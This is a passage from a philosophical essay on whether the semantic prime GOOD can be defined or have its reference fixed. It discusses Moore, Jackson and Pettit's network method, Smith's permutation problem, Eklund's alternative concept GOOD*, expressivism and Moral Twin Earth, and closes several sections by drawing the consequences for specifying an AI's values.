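Finding a minimal set is a very hard computation, and the figures for the two larger dictionaries are only close to the minimum.

These sets are several times larger than the list of 65 primes, but that is weak evidence against NSM. The researchers ignored grammar and left out words such as "if", which NSM counts among its primes. The lexicographers also weren't looking for the shortest possible list. The Cambridge and Longman dictionaries are for people with a limited English vocabulary, and are supposed to define everything with 2,000 words that their users probably already know. A bigger problem for NSM is that each dictionary has a vast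 number of different minimal grounding sets, all the same size. Goddard himself wrote that the theory would be in trouble if there were several equally viable sets of primes and no grounds for choosing between them. He could reply that a prime has to be simpler than the words it defines, which a network of arrows can't show.

A dictionary connects words only with other words, so Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues conclude that people must learn the words in any grounding set, whether it has 65 members or 1,396, in some other way. They think people do this through the senses and through action, with feedback on whether they have classified something correctly. One of the researchers, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, argues in *Language Writ Large* (2024) that ChatGPT lacks this direct connection between words and things, and that learning from words alone is parasitic on it.

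In a passing mention of "good", Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2014) think that a learner could pick up the word from positive and negative examples, "that's good" and "that's not good", although goodness is fairly abstract. This method works well for their main example, telling edible mushrooms from poisonous toadstools, because someone who gets it wrong falls ill. With "good", most of the correction comes from other people. Children in the northern and southern villages would receive different corrections about the beam, so they could learn to apply "good" to different things even if their teachers were equally careful.

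### Goddard and Moore on an indefinable GOOD

The linguist George Lakoff associated semantic primitives with an attempt to define meaning as correspondence with the real world, which he considered mistaken. Goddard agrees that the attempt was mistaken, but replies that NSM's primes are purely conceptual and "not supposed to correspond to any entities or facts in a postulated 'objective reality'".

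Moore (1903), in *Principia Ethica*, also held that good is indefinable, by which he meant that it has no parts into which it can be analysed. He applied this to the predicate "good", not to "the good", his term for everything the predicate applies to. Wierzbicka could agree with all of this. But Moore also thought that the predicate stands for something objective, so that a claim that a thing is good in itself is true or false. On that view, GOOD would have a definite extension even though no definition could reveal it.

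In his last chapter, Moore concluded that very many different things are good in themselves, and that they share no other property that belongs only to them. If he is right, we have less reason to expect a simple rule behind people's verdicts.

Moore called claims about what is good in itself "Intuitions", and he says in his preface that he means only that nobody can prove them. Readers often take him to mean that we detect goodness with a special faculty, but he denies that any way of arriving at a belief guarantees that it is true. To avoid error, he advises making sure that we have the right question in mind and no other. If two careful people follow this advice and still disagree, they have nothing further to try. Moore also does not explain how the word "good" came to stand for goodness and not some other property, which a reference-fixing account would have to explain.

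### Testing the reduction of GOOD to WANT

Defining GOOD in terms of WANT would leave one fewer undefined evaluative word. It might also make the remaining problem easier, because psychologists can ask people what they want and watch what they choose. Moore directed his best-known argument, the open question argument, against definitions of this kind.

According to Shackel (2021), Moore tries to show that good is simple by ruling out two other possibilities, that it is complex and that it is meaningless. If good were complex, some definition of it would be correct. One definition Moore considers is "what we desire to desire". He replies that we can grant that we desire to desire something and still sensibly ask whether it is good. If the two expressions meant the same, that question would be as pointless as asking whether bachelors are unmarried.

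The same test seems to count against defining GOOD in terms of WANT. People often want revenge, yet it makes sense to ask whether revenge is good. Moore accused John Stuart Mill of overlooking this difference when Mill argued from what people desire to what is desirable.

As a test of meaning, however, the open-question argument would refute most explications, because a correct definition need not be obvious. An English speaker who reads Wierzbicka's nine components can sensibly ask whether an act that fits all of them really is unfair, especially since Wierzbicka thinks many English speakers consciously believe that fairness is equity. NSM linguists therefore cannot consistently use the argument to show that GOOD is a prime. Goddard's substitution test, which uses the sentence "She said something good about him", is better evidence.

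Neither test shows that what is good has nothing to do with what people want. Before chemists knew the composition of water, it was an open question whether water was H₂O. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to distinguish two standards for a definition. On the usual view of words like "water", "water is H₂O" has no actual or possible counterexamples, but it does not give the word's sense. Being good could likewise consist in being wanted in some way, even though GOOD does not mean that.

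A description can also fix what a word refers to without being its meaning. In an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, people could introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. The name is not short for that description, since the same man might never have killed anyone. Similarly, a defender of the primes could leave GOOD undefined and propose that a description containing WANT fixes its reference. Neither the open question argument nor the substitution test would apply to this proposal. But the description would have to specify whose wants count and what happens when they conflict. The man wants to keep his beam and his neighbours want a share of it, and WANT does not settle which of them should get their way.

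### Why the argument does not apply equally to BIG and BEFORE

This argument may seem to prove too much, because it also applies to other undefined primes, such as BIG and BEFORE. Definitions built on them are just as conservative, so a definition of "giant" leaves open what BIG covers. Goddard even lists BIG and SMALL in the same group of primes as GOOD and BAD. Yet nobody thinks engineers need a theory of reference before they tell a robot to fetch the big box.

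The logical point does apply to every prime, but it is fairly clear that agreement in judgment and measurement can settle what BIG refers to where definitions cannot. Although a big mouse is smaller than a small elephant, people who have settled that they mean big for a mouse will mostly agree about which mice are big. If they disagree about two particular mice, they can measure them. Some cases will be borderline, but these rarely matter much.

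BEFORE is similar, although its place on the list of primes is contested. Goddard mentions a study by Jürgen Bohnemeyer that found no words for BEFORE and AFTER in Yucatec Maya, and Myhill's claim that Biblical Hebrew has no word for BAD. Goddard thinks both objections can be answered. Even if Bohnemeyer is right, his finding is about vocabulary and gives no reason to think that Maya and English speakers would disagree about whether the lightning came before the thunder.

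People can agree on all such facts and still disagree about what is good. Both villages may know how heavy the beam is, who dragged it up the beach and who has gone without timber this winter. Yet the southerners think keeping the beam is plainly bad and the northerners think it is plainly all right, so this is not a borderline case. It is hard to think of a measurement that would settle the disagreement.

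The contrast with other primes is partly one of degree. Few people dispute, for example, that it is bad to torture someone for fun. Some other primes also have disputed extensions. People disagree about whether a foetus counts under PEOPLE, so any rule about what is "bad for other people" is open to the same dispute.

Mistakes about GOOD are also harder to notice than mistakes about BIG. A robot that misjudges BIG brings the wrong box, and someone finds out when the contents do not fit. An AI that chooses its actions using a mistaken concept of GOOD may evaluate the results with the same concept, and so find nothing wrong. This risk arises because of GOOD's practical role in choosing, advising, praising and blaming. Some philosophers think this role also fixes what GOOD refers to.

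## Whether GOOD's role in thought and action fixes its reference

Nobody can paraphrase GOOD in simpler words, but GOOD has many connections to other concepts and to behaviour. People who think something is good usually want it, recommend it and praise whoever brings it about. If exactly one property had all these connections, GOOD could refer to that property without having a definition. To identify that property, some philosophers use every connection they can find, including ordinary opinions about which acts are good. Others make the bolder claim that GOOD's practical role alone is enough.

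### The network method

In 1970 the philosopher David Lewis, building on work by Frank Ramsey from the 1920s, explained how to define several unknown terms at once by their connections. Suppose a detective has established that X opened the vault for Y, that Y is X's brother, and that Y then drove the van. If exactly one pair of people in town fits this story, the detective knows who X and Y are without defining either letter separately.

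Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, apply this method to moral words. They start from folk morality, ordinary people's beliefs about right and wrong, and find three kinds of clause in it. Input clauses go from plain descriptions to moral verdicts, as in "inflicting suffering is bad". Internal role clauses connect moral words with one another, as in "what is best is always permissible". Output clauses connect moral beliefs with behaviour. For example, people who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

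The method then has four steps:

1. Join all the clauses into one long sentence, T(GOOD, BAD, RIGHT, ...).
2. Replace each moral word with a variable, which gives T(x₁, x₂, x₃, ...).
3. Look for properties that make this sentence true when they take the place of the variables.
4. Take GOOD to refer to whichever property ends up in GOOD's place.

In symbols, with x₁ standing in for GOOD,

*y* is good if and only if (∃x₁) ... (∃xₙ) [*y* has x₁ & T(x₁, ..., xₙ)].

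No moral word remains on the right-hand side.

Jackson and Pettit's main argument for this account is that it explains how people debate moral theories. Critics of utilitarianism object that it would sometimes permit punishing the innocent (an input clause), that it never lets anyone do less than the best (an internal role clause), and that nobody could live up to it (an output clause). If utilitarians could answer all of these objections, Jackson and Pettit think, there would be nothing left to argue about. That seems roughly right as a description of the debate, but Moore could have used the same clauses as evidence about which things have his indefinable property of goodness.

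Jackson and Pettit offer the formula as an account of what moral words *mean*. If they are right, GOOD can be defined, so it is not a prime. A defender of the primes can instead treat the formula as a description that only fixes GOOD's reference, as a description does for "Jack the Ripper".

### A small case with GOOD, BAD, WANT and FEEL

Three platitudes are enough to try the method out.

1. Nothing is both good and bad.
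2. When something good happens to people they feel something good, and when something bad happens to them they feel something bad.
3. People want most of the good things that can happen to them, and don't want most of the bad things.

If we replace GOOD with *x* and BAD with *y* but keep WANT and FEEL, the platitudes about opposites and about feelings stay the same when we swap *x* and *y*. With only those two platitudes, GOOD could just as well refer to everything we call bad. The platitude about WANT rules out this swap, because people don't want most of the things we call bad.

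Suppose only six things can happen to people: a hot meal, a friend's visit, revenge on a rival, a wasp sting, a burglary and a dental filling. People want the first three and don't want the last three. To keep the numbers small, suppose also that each event is either good or bad. There are then 2⁶ = 64 ways to sort the events into good and bad.

A sorting fits the platitude about WANT if the good pile contains more wanted events than unwanted ones. (The bad pile then contains more unwanted events than wanted ones, since there are three of each.) Of the 64 sortings, 20 do not fit because the good pile has equal numbers of both. The other 44 form 22 pairs, in which one sorting is the other with the piles exchanged. Exactly one sorting in each pair fits, which leaves 22. The platitude about feelings excludes none of these, because we can always count the feeling that goes with an event as good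 or bad to match the event.

One of the 22 sortings has the meal, the visit and the filling in the good pile, which many people would accept. Another has the meal, the revenge and the burglary there. Applied literally to this case, Jackson and Pettit's formula would make all six events both good and bad, which is absurd. The formula counts an event as good if it has *some* property that fits in GOOD's place, and each event is in the good pile of at least one surviving sorting and in the bad pile of another. Lewis originally avoided this by requiring that exactly one set of properties fit, but then GOOD would refer to nothing here.

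The case also depends on keeping WANT fixed. If we replaced WANT and DON'T WANT with variables too, GOOD and BAD could swap places again, as long as WANT and DON'T WANT also swapped. So we need something outside the network to identify which attitude is wanting. This is not very difficult, since people tend to pursue what they want.

### Smith's permutation problem

The philosopher Michael Smith described a more general form of this difficulty, the permutation problem, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), using colour as his example. In a simplified version, red, yellow, green and blue form a circle, with red next to yellow and blue and opposite green. Everyone who knows the colour words also knows that red things look red to people with normal sight in daylight. Once variables replace all the colour words, including the one in "look red", the network consists of four places in a circle. There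 are 24 ways to put the four colours into these places, and 8 of them keep the same colours next to and opposite each other, so any of the four can occupy the place for red.

Smith concluded that such a network leaves out what distinguishes one colour from another. He suspected that moral words have the same problem, because people explain them largely in terms of one another.

Links to particular things outside the circle would solve the problem for colours. "Ripe tomatoes are red" reduces the 8 arrangements to 2, and "lemons are yellow" leaves only the correct one. Smith could not add these sentences, because he was discussing definitions, and someone can understand "red" without having heard of tomatoes. But a description that only has to fix reference may include ordinary facts.

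For GOOD, input clauses play the role of the tomatoes and lemons. If we add "revenge is bad" to the small case, 6 of the 22 sortings remain. If we also add "a filling is good", only one remains, with the meal, the visit and the filling in the good pile. Without the link to WANT, those two verdicts would have left 16 sortings, so the link narrows the possibilities considerably once there are some verdicts. This is the greatest strength of the network method, and a specification in primes could use it.

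Real networks of concepts are much larger, but even a large network can fail to determine reference. Schroeter and Schroeter (2021), in *Bad News for Ardent Normative Realists?*, recall an argument of Putnam's that works without the symmetry of a colour circle. If the connections between a person's concepts are the only constraint, indefinitely many bizarre assignments of reference will make all of that person's beliefs true, provided the beliefs are consistent. Lewis replied that reference also depends on the world, because some properties are easier to refer to than others.

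### Whose platitudes count

We supplied the verdicts on revenge and fillings. People in a society with a strict code of honour might think revenge is good, and the same method would then rule out the sorting we prefer. Likewise, the two villages that disagree about the beam would put different input clauses into their networks.

Jackson and Pettit have two answers. The hopeful one is that people will improve folk morality by removing its contradictions and dropping attitudes they come to regret, until everyone converges on a "mature folk morality", which fixes the meaning of moral words. They point out that many people who publish on ethics must expect to convince somebody. This is evidence that ethicists are optimistic, but not much evidence that they are right to be. The other answer is to accept that there may be several mature moralities, similar but not identical. Some moral disputes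 would then be merely verbal, because the two sides would mean different things by "good".

In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow defend a more forgiving version of the method. On their version, a moral word refers to whatever comes closest to playing its role, as long as it comes close enough. Some of what people believe about morality can therefore be false, just as folk physics confuses weight with mass. They also argue that people can disagree without meaning the same thing by their words, because what matters is whether their attitudes conflict. The villagers could then have a real dispute about the beam even if "bad" had a different extension in each village.

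Allowing for errors is sensible, but we then need to say what counts as coming close to satisfying the platitudes. One candidate for GOOD might fit nearly all our verdicts but have only a weak link to what people want, while another might fit fewer verdicts but have a stronger link. The platitudes don't determine how much weight each of them should have, so an AI that used this method would need the weights as well.

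### Whether practical role is enough by itself

People who disagree about input clauses still use their words for "good" to choose, advise, praise and blame. If this practical role fixed reference by itself, differences of opinion between societies would not affect what those words refer to. The philosopher Matti Eklund calls a concept *referentially normative* if its practical role determines its reference. Schroeter and Schroeter note that if "right" were such a concept, humans and intelligent spiders could disagree about what is right, however different their opinions, as long as both had a word with that role.

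Some words seem to get their reference from a role. McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, gives the example of "and". We may infer "P and Q" from P together with Q, so it must be true when both parts are true. We may also infer each part from "P and Q", so it must be false when either part is false. These two rules cover every case without anyone having to point at an example of "and".

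The practical role of GOOD mostly concerns what people do after they judge something good, and it includes no rule about when to make that judgment. Schroeter and Schroeter illustrate this with four people who use the same predicate to guide their choices. Anne applies it only to acts of selfless charity, Beth to acts of wanton cruelty, Chris to satisfying his current whim, and Doug to eating pizza. Each lives in a separate community that roughly agrees with them. If practical role fixes reference, all four are talking about the same property.

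Suppose this property is maximising happiness. Schroeter and Schroeter object that this would help to explain Anne's behaviour but not what Beth, Chris and Doug say and do. It would also be arbitrary to hold Doug to that standard, since nothing in his own use of the word supports it. They add that a glutton's word "pizza" could guide all his choices too, and we would still take it to refer to pizza.

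The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood tried in 2001 to explain how a value word's role fixes its reference. On his account, roughly, anyone who judges one option better than another is committed to preferring it, and "better" refers to whatever relation makes such preferences correct. J. Robert G. Williams made a similar proposal in 2018, which Schroeter and Schroeter explain with the word "wrong". People who judge an act wrong should blame whoever did it, so an interpreter trying to see them as reasonable will take "wrong" to refer to the property that makes blame reasonable. If it is reasonable to live by Kant's categorical imperative, "wrong" refers to violating it, even when used by someone who has never heard of Kant.

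Williams supports this by comparing "green" with the invented word "grue", which applies to things first examined before some future date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. Both words fit all the emeralds anyone has seen. On his view, we take people to mean green because it is reasonable to generalise from past cases of green and not from past cases of grue. Schroeter and Schroeter reply that, for "wrong", the proposal works only if the rule about blame is like a stipulated definition and people's habits of classification have no effect on what the word refers to, which is a strong assumption about how people understand moral words.

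These theories are also difficult to use for specifying values. Wedgwood's depends on facts about which preferences are correct, and Williams's on facts about what is reasonable. If such facts exist, GOOD may well have a definite reference. But an AI would have to know which preferences are correct before it could work out what GOOD refers to, and that is very close to what its designers wanted it to learn from GOOD.

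### A community with the concept GOOD*

If practical role does not fix reference, two concepts could share a role and still apply to different things. Eklund explored this possibility in his 2017 book *Choosing Normative Concepts*. A community might use a concept GOOD* to deliberate, advise and praise exactly as we use GOOD, although GOOD* applies to different things. McPherson's review of the book describes one member of this community, whom Eklund calls Bad Guy. If we tell Bad Guy that what he did was not good, he can agree and correctly reply that it was good*. He can answer every further criticism the same way.

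We want a neutral way to ask whether GOOD or GOOD* is the right concept to live by. Asking whether it is good to be guided by GOOD doesn't provide one, because the answer is trivially yes, and the other community gets an equally trivial yes when it asks whether it is good* to be guided by GOOD*. Drake's *Review of Matti Eklund, "Choosing Normative Concepts"* (2020) describes the resulting worry as one of ineffability, since there seems to be no vocabulary in which to ask the neutral question.

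Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, argues that asking which concept is privileged also fails. If "privileged" is a normative word, the other community can have its own word, "privileged*", and its concept will be privileged*. If "privileged" is purely descriptive, knowing that GOOD has the relevant feature does not settle whether to act on GOOD, and someone else can propose a different feature.

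GOOD* is worrying because a whole community could live by it while making no mistakes about the facts. The mere existence of a rival property would not be enough to cause this worry. *The Normative Pluriverse* (Eklund 2020) defines a property that belongs to whatever we ought to do, except helping someone cross the street on a Thursday, and nobody is troubled that this property exists.

Even so, this is not a problem for someone who is content to say that there are facts about what is good and facts about what is good*, and no further question. Eklund says this may be his own view. His target is the *ardent realist*, who thinks that reality itself favours some ways of acting. He argued in 2017 that ardent realists have to hold that practical role fixes reference, and so deny that the other community is possible.

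That may not be enough, because a third community could have concepts whose role differs slightly from GOOD's but still competes with it, and the same question would arise about those. Eklund suggests that perhaps only one of the competing roles has a corresponding normative property. Drake points out that ardent realists also want that role to be *ours*, and that many readers will see little reason to accept the suggestion.

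### Replies to Eklund

McPherson objects that Eklund could show that a community with GOOD* is impossible without showing that reality favours what is good. McPherson imagines a word that follows the rules for "and" until a certain date and the rules for "or" afterwards. Its rules fix what it contributes to the truth of a sentence, but nobody would say that reality favours using it.

McPherson proposes that ardent realists answer the question directly. Some norms, such as those of chess and etiquette, have no special authority over what we do. Others, if there are any, do have such authority, and McPherson calls the corresponding properties *authoritatively normative*. If goodness is one of these properties and goodness* is not, the two communities do not have equal standing. Eklund's Bad Guy can say that goodness* is authoritative*, but McPherson thinks this adds nothing. Insisting that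 there is always a matching property of equal standing just denies that any property has real authority, and realists already knew that some people deny this.

This seems a fair reply on behalf of realism, but it does little to explain what GOOD refers to. Even if exactly one of the two properties has authority, we would still need a reason to think that our word refers to that one and that Bad Guy's does not. McPherson suggests that GOOD's role includes what comes before a judgment as well as what comes after it, because people try to get the answer right and treat evidence as relevant. He is right, and this makes GOOD look more like a word that refers to something. But Anne and Beth could both be careful about evidence and still count different things as evidence.

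In *Understanding the Alternative Normative Concepts*, Spiller (2026) argues that Eklund's challenge relies on an unstated assumption about what makes two normative concepts different, and that realists are free to reject it. If they do, the supposed alternatives are not alternatives. Eklund therefore needs to defend the assumption.

### Expressivism

Expressivists think that moral judgments express attitudes rather than represent facts. On their view, calling something good expresses an attitude such as approval without reporting that one has it, just as "ouch" expresses pain without reporting it. An expressivist can therefore agree with Goddard that "this is good" does not mean "I want this".

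Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, restates three claims that help to explain why the view is attractive: that moral judgments express beliefs about objective facts, that people who judge an act to be right have some motivation to do it, and that motivation requires a desire, which is different from a belief. Each claim is plausible, but they are hard to combine. Expressivists give up the first. Smith kept it. According to Suikkanen (2024), in *How to Dissolve the Moral Problem*, Smith hoped to reconcile it with the other two by analysing moral judgments in terms of what fully rational versions of ourselves would want us to do.

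R. M. Hare, whose theory is a close relative of expressivism, held in 1952 that value words have the special function of commending. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* retells his case of a missionary who applies "good" to meek and gentle people and a cannibal who applies it to bold collectors of scalps. If "good" stood only for the qualities each has in mind, they would be talking about different things. Hare thought they disagree, because they are commending different kinds of people.

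Schroeter and Schroeter's argument gives expressivism some indirect support. They think that if the only rule for a word is that people who apply it must go on to choose and feel in certain ways, it makes more sense to say that the word expresses a commitment than that it refers to a property. They also point out that this leaves out how people reason with "right" and "wrong", collect evidence about what is right or wrong, and revise their opinions, much as they do with "gold".

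Expressivists have a well-known difficulty explaining how we reason with value words. Someone who says "if stealing is wrong, then getting your little brother to steal is wrong" has not expressed disapproval of stealing, yet that sentence and "stealing is wrong" together imply that getting your little brother to steal is wrong. Expressivists have proposed several explanations, but Schroeter and Schroeter think the question is still open. Explications that only report what people think, such as the one for "lie", avoid the difficulty, because an expressivist can take them to say that people approve or disapprove. But draft rules of the form "it is bad if someone does this" contain an "if" that expressivists must explain.

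### Whether expressivism avoids Eklund's problem

In his 2026 paper, Eklund rejects the suggestion that the community with GOOD* is no longer a problem if GOOD has no reference to fix. He allows that an expressivist may also want to say that reality favours some acts, so he asks whether expressivism makes this any easier to defend.

One attempt uses Allan Gibbard's idea of the last "ought" before action, which people use when they have all the facts and are deciding what to do. Perhaps everyone who deliberates must have a concept with this role. Eklund replies that this would not show that all such concepts refer to the same thing.

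Another attempt uses a thin notion of truth, on which calling a sentence true just repeats what the sentence expresses. If we approve of an act, we can then call both "this is good" and "this is good*" true, so the conflict between the two concepts seems to disappear. Eklund answers that this shows only that one speaker expresses the same approval with both words, and gives no reason to think that reality favours the act.

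Eklund also discusses Camil Golub, who argued in 2022 that expressivists can rule out rival concepts. Golub thinks that if the other community's concept really competes with ours, we can use ordinary moral argument to show that our claims are true and theirs are false. Eklund asks what would make ours true and theirs false. If it is the way the world is, or the role of the concept, realists can give the same answer, and expressivism has contributed nothing.

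Eklund is more sympathetic to one use of expressivism. After we have settled what is good and what is good*, there still seems to be a question about what to do. Perhaps this question calls for a decision and has no factual answer. Clarke-Doane (2021) argues along these lines in *From Non-Usability to Non-Factualism* that knowing a moral theory is never enough to settle deliberation about what to do. This view explains why the question of which concept to live by seemed real but was so hard to state. It also means giving up the idea that the question has an answer in reality.

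### What an AI would still need

An engineer can give an AI's concept much of GOOD's practical role by making the AI choose whatever it classifies as good. But Beth's concept has that role too, and she applies it to cruelty, so the engineer still has to determine what the AI classifies as good. If the network method is right, this requires input clauses, some way of weighing them against the other platitudes, and a decision about whose clauses to use when societies disagree.

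If expressivists are right, we couldn't discover what GOOD refers to by learning more about the world, the way chemists discovered what water is. People who instructed an AI to "do good things" would be expressing approval of something without saying what they approve of. They would still have to say whose attitudes should guide the AI, how it should treat people who disapprove, and whether it should change course if those attitudes change.

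Clarke-Doane's argument also implies that even if an AI knew everything about what is good and what is good*, this knowledge would not by itself make it act on one and ignore the other. Something in how people built or trained it would have to do that.

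## Whether the world fixes what GOOD refers to

Some moral realists think we can discover what "good" refers to in much the way that chemists discovered what water is. If "good" works as Putnam thought "water" does, GOOD's lack of a definition is not a problem, because the world fixes the referent and we can find out more about it later.

Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, points out that if the world fixes what "good" refers to, this would explain how people with very different beliefs about what is good can still be talking about the same thing, and how one person's views can change without a change of subject. On this view, "good" might also turn out to refer to nothing, like "phlogiston", the name for a substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things.

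### Boyd's account of causal regulation

In the simplest causal theory, a word refers to whatever people first applied it to, as long as later speakers intend to use it for the same thing. *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) describes a version for "right" and "wrong". But on this theory, the first people to use a moral word could hardly have made mistakes with it. Hambly (2024), in *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument*, compares this with naming a baby. Hambly's parents couldn't at first have been wrong about who Jesse Hambly was, but our ancestors could certainly have been wrong about what they ought to do.

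The philosopher Richard Boyd avoided this problem in 1988 by looking at how people use a word over time. Roughly, he proposed that

a term *t* refers to a property *k* if and only if some causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say using *t* approximately true of *k*.

The mechanisms typically include ways of recognising *k* in easy cases, teaching that passes on roughly true beliefs about *k*, and deference to experts. When they are in place, *k* *causally regulates* the use of *t*, and using *t* gives people what Boyd calls epistemic access to *k*, which means they can find out more about it. In 1750, for example, people could recognise water in a river or a well, and as chemistry developed, what people said using the word "water" became truer of H₂O.

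Boyd thinks that many scientific kinds are *homeostatic property clusters*, groups of properties that tend to occur together because some of them promote others or because a common process maintains them. As Hambly explains, Boyd suggests that goodness is a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, such as love, friendship, health and control over one's own life. Health presumably makes it easier to keep friends, and friends can help a person stay healthy. Goodness need not have anything like a chemical formula, but people would still have to investigate what belongs in the cluster. Boyd expects such clusters to have borderline cases that nobody could settle without distorting the category.

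A designer using this account would need to know which property regulates people's use of "good". That looks like a question historians and psychologists could in principle study without first deciding what is good, which is the account's main attraction for value specification. But the evidence may not identify a single property. Someone who returns a lost wallet usually makes its owner happy and also follows a rule that everyone could follow. If people learn "good" from thousands of acts like this, either property could be the one that regulates the word.

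Counterfeits raise another difficulty. Geirsson (2003), in *Moral Twin Earth*, imagines explorers finding animals that look exactly like tigers but are reptiles. He argues that Boyd has to count them as tigers, since the look of an animal is what regulates our use of the word. This seems hasty, because Boyd's definition concerns what happens over time, and people who examined the animals would probably stop calling them tigers. Still, flattery can look a lot like kindness, so an AI that learned "good" from how acts look would need some way to check more than their appearance, as people could by examining the animals.

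### The Moral Twin Earth argument

In 1991 the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted Putnam's thought experiment into the best-known objection to Boyd.

1. Suppose that Boyd is right, and that on Earth the property of maximising overall happiness regulates the use of "good".
2. Imagine a planet, Moral Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like ours. Its inhabitants also have a word "good". They apply it to actions, people and institutions, usually act on their judgments about what is "good", and give those judgments great weight in deciding what to do.
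3. On Moral Twin Earth a different property regulates the word, that of following rules one could will everybody to follow. The reason is that Twin Earthlings feel guilt more strongly than we do, and sympathy less strongly.
4. Boyd's theory then implies that "good" refers to one property here and another property there.
5. An Earthling says it would be good to kill one innocent person to save many, and a Twin Earthling says it would not be good. According to the theory, both may be right, because they are talking about different properties.
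6. But they seem to disagree with each other, so the theory is wrong about "good".

The comparison with water is meant to clarify the intuition in the last step. Freiman (2014) explains in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* that travellers to Putnam's Twin Earth will stop arguing with the locals about what water is made of once they learn that XYZ regulates the word "water" there, whereas travellers to Moral Twin Earth will keep arguing about the innocent person even after they learn what regulates "good".

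The argument also assumes that people can disagree in this way only if their words refer to the same property. Geirsson rejects this. His intuition is that the two words refer to different properties and the speakers still disagree. Who is right makes little difference to value specification. If the words refer to different properties, a designer has to choose which planet's property to use, and if they refer to the same one, finding out what regulates each word has not revealed which property it is.

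Horgan and Timmons have used the same kind of argument against other theories, including the network method. Freiman describes it as a dilemma. Either a theory's requirements are so loose that several properties meet them, or they pick out one property on Earth but we can imagine a planet where they pick out another.

### Whether the two planets would come to agree

Väyrynen says in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* that the argument overlooks part of Boyd's definition. For a word to refer to a property, the property must not only cause people to use the word but do so in a way that tends to make their beliefs about the property truer. Väyrynen calls this an epistemic condition on reference, and asks what would happen if people on both planets kept reasoning about what is good, without bias or flukes.

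If people on the two planets came to agree, Boyd's theory would very probably imply that they had been referring to the same property all along, which fits the intuition. If they never agreed, realists would have to say that people on at most one planet were getting closer to the truth about moral goodness. Those on the other must give "good" a different role, have started from worse beliefs, or reason by worse methods. Väyrynen thinks that in each case it is no longer obvious that the two words refer to the same thing. People whose methods never lead them towards goodness may be reliably investigating something else, which a referee for the paper named "quoodness".

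One objection is that people on both planets could improve by learning to recognise the many acts that have both properties, and still differ about the rest. Väyrynen replies that they would disagree even about the acts that have both properties. Earthlings would say that returning the wallet would not have been good if it had made people less happy overall, and Twin Earthlings would deny this.

The reply weakens the argument, because it is hard to have a clear intuition about people who reason well and get steadily further from the truth. But Twin Earthlings could use the same reply to conclude that they refer to goodness and we refer to quoodness. Väyrynen also leaves open whether reference has an epistemic condition.

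A designer who relied on this version would have to predict where people's moral reasoning would lead if nothing distorted it, which requires knowing what counts as a distortion. Väyrynen mentions self-interest as one. The man in the northern village who dragged a beam up the beach wants to keep it, and that wish may cloud his judgment or may help him notice something true about what people deserve for their work. The designer would struggle to tell which without already having a view about whether he deserves the beam.

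### Moral kinds instead of natural kinds

Sayre-McCord accepts that reference depends on what regulates our words, but he denies that science determines which kinds matter for "good". Two samples of water may share many properties, such as being drinkable or having been collected in the morning. Their being H₂O settles what "water" refers to only because we use chemistry to decide which similarities are relevant. For "good", we use moral theory. Even if we discovered that everything that shaped our use of "good" was pleasant, we could still reject the view that goodness is pleasure.

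He therefore proposes that moral words refer to *moral kinds*, the kinds that would appear in the best normative theory. The Twin Earthlings' word refers to goodness if the things that regulate its use are in fact good, even if they have little else in common with the good things on Earth.

Sayre-McCord thinks we already treat one another this way. Followers of the philosopher John Rawls judge whether an institution is just by his two principles, utilitarians by overall happiness, and egalitarians by how equally the institution distributes goods. We take them to have competing views about justice because we think they have all been responding to examples of it. If members of a community used "justice" only for conformity to their own rules, and those rules were not even approximately just, he would say that their word did not refer to justice, even if it guided what they did.

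This account fits the way people argue about ethics better than Boyd's does, but it gives a designer no way to find out what is good. Sayre-McCord says we need to know whether the Twin Earthlings' use of the word "is appropriately regulated by what is in fact good". We would need the best normative theory to learn what GOOD refers to, and anyone who had that theory would already know what is good. People also needed chemistry to find out what "water" refers to, so this is not a fault in a theory of reference. But chemists agree about water, and Sayre-McCord admits there is no such agreement about value, although he is optimistic that normative theory can make progress.

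### How much the intuition is worth

The philosopher J. L. Dowell argued in 2016 that intuitions about Moral Twin Earth are poor evidence. Dowell's main contrast, quoted in Sinhababu's *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, is that Putnam asks readers to judge what their own word "water" applies to, while Horgan and Timmons ask them whether a word in an imaginary language means the same as one of theirs. On Dowell's view, people who are competent with "good" can use it to communicate, coordinate and collect information without knowing when a word in another language would have the same meaning.

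Geirsson adds that Moral Twin Earth changes many properties at once, that our moral convictions make it hard to judge the case objectively, and that the story uses the theoretical phrase "causally regulated", which is not neutral. In *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons defend the intuitions against Jorn Sonderholm's attempt to debunk them.

Mark van Roojen replied to Dowell in 2018 that translators also judge whether words in different languages have the same meaning, and that such judgments may be good evidence even if they do not come from competence in one's own language. Hambly expects Dowell to answer that translation is a job for field linguists, not philosophers, and hopes somebody will ask field linguists about Moral Twin Earth.

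NSM linguists identify words for GOOD without requiring speakers to agree about which things are good. By that standard, the Twin Earthlings' word "good" probably expresses GOOD. This is evidence that the word means the same on both planets, but it leaves open whether it refers to the same property on both.

Even if Dowell is right, this only removes an objection to causal theories and does not identify what GOOD refers to. Dowell also describes a related account, based on Ruth Millikan's work, on which a concept refers to whatever it corresponded to when it performed the function that explains why people kept it. A designer could investigate what GOOD corresponded to without knowing what is good, but would need to know a great deal about the history of moral words.

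### Cases that involve only one person

Sinhababu's cases do not depend on whether two people disagree. In one of them, an astronaut wakes up in an alien hospital after a crash. The nurse knows the astronaut comes from one of two nearly identical planets, one where aggregate happiness regulates moral concepts and one where treating people as ends in themselves does. She asks whether to push a fat man off a bridge to block a runaway trolley and save five people. The astronaut is sure this would be wrong. Investigators then trace the spaceship to the planet where happiness regulates moral concepts, and the nurse concludes the crash must have damaged the astronaut's moral judgment.

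Sinhababu thinks the astronaut should not now accept that it is right to push the man. If the question were whether water is H₂O or XYZ, the astronaut could reasonably accept whichever answer matched the liquid on the home planet. For readers who think pushing the man is right anyway, Sinhababu suggests replacing the home planet with one where the word "right" applies to killing strangers.

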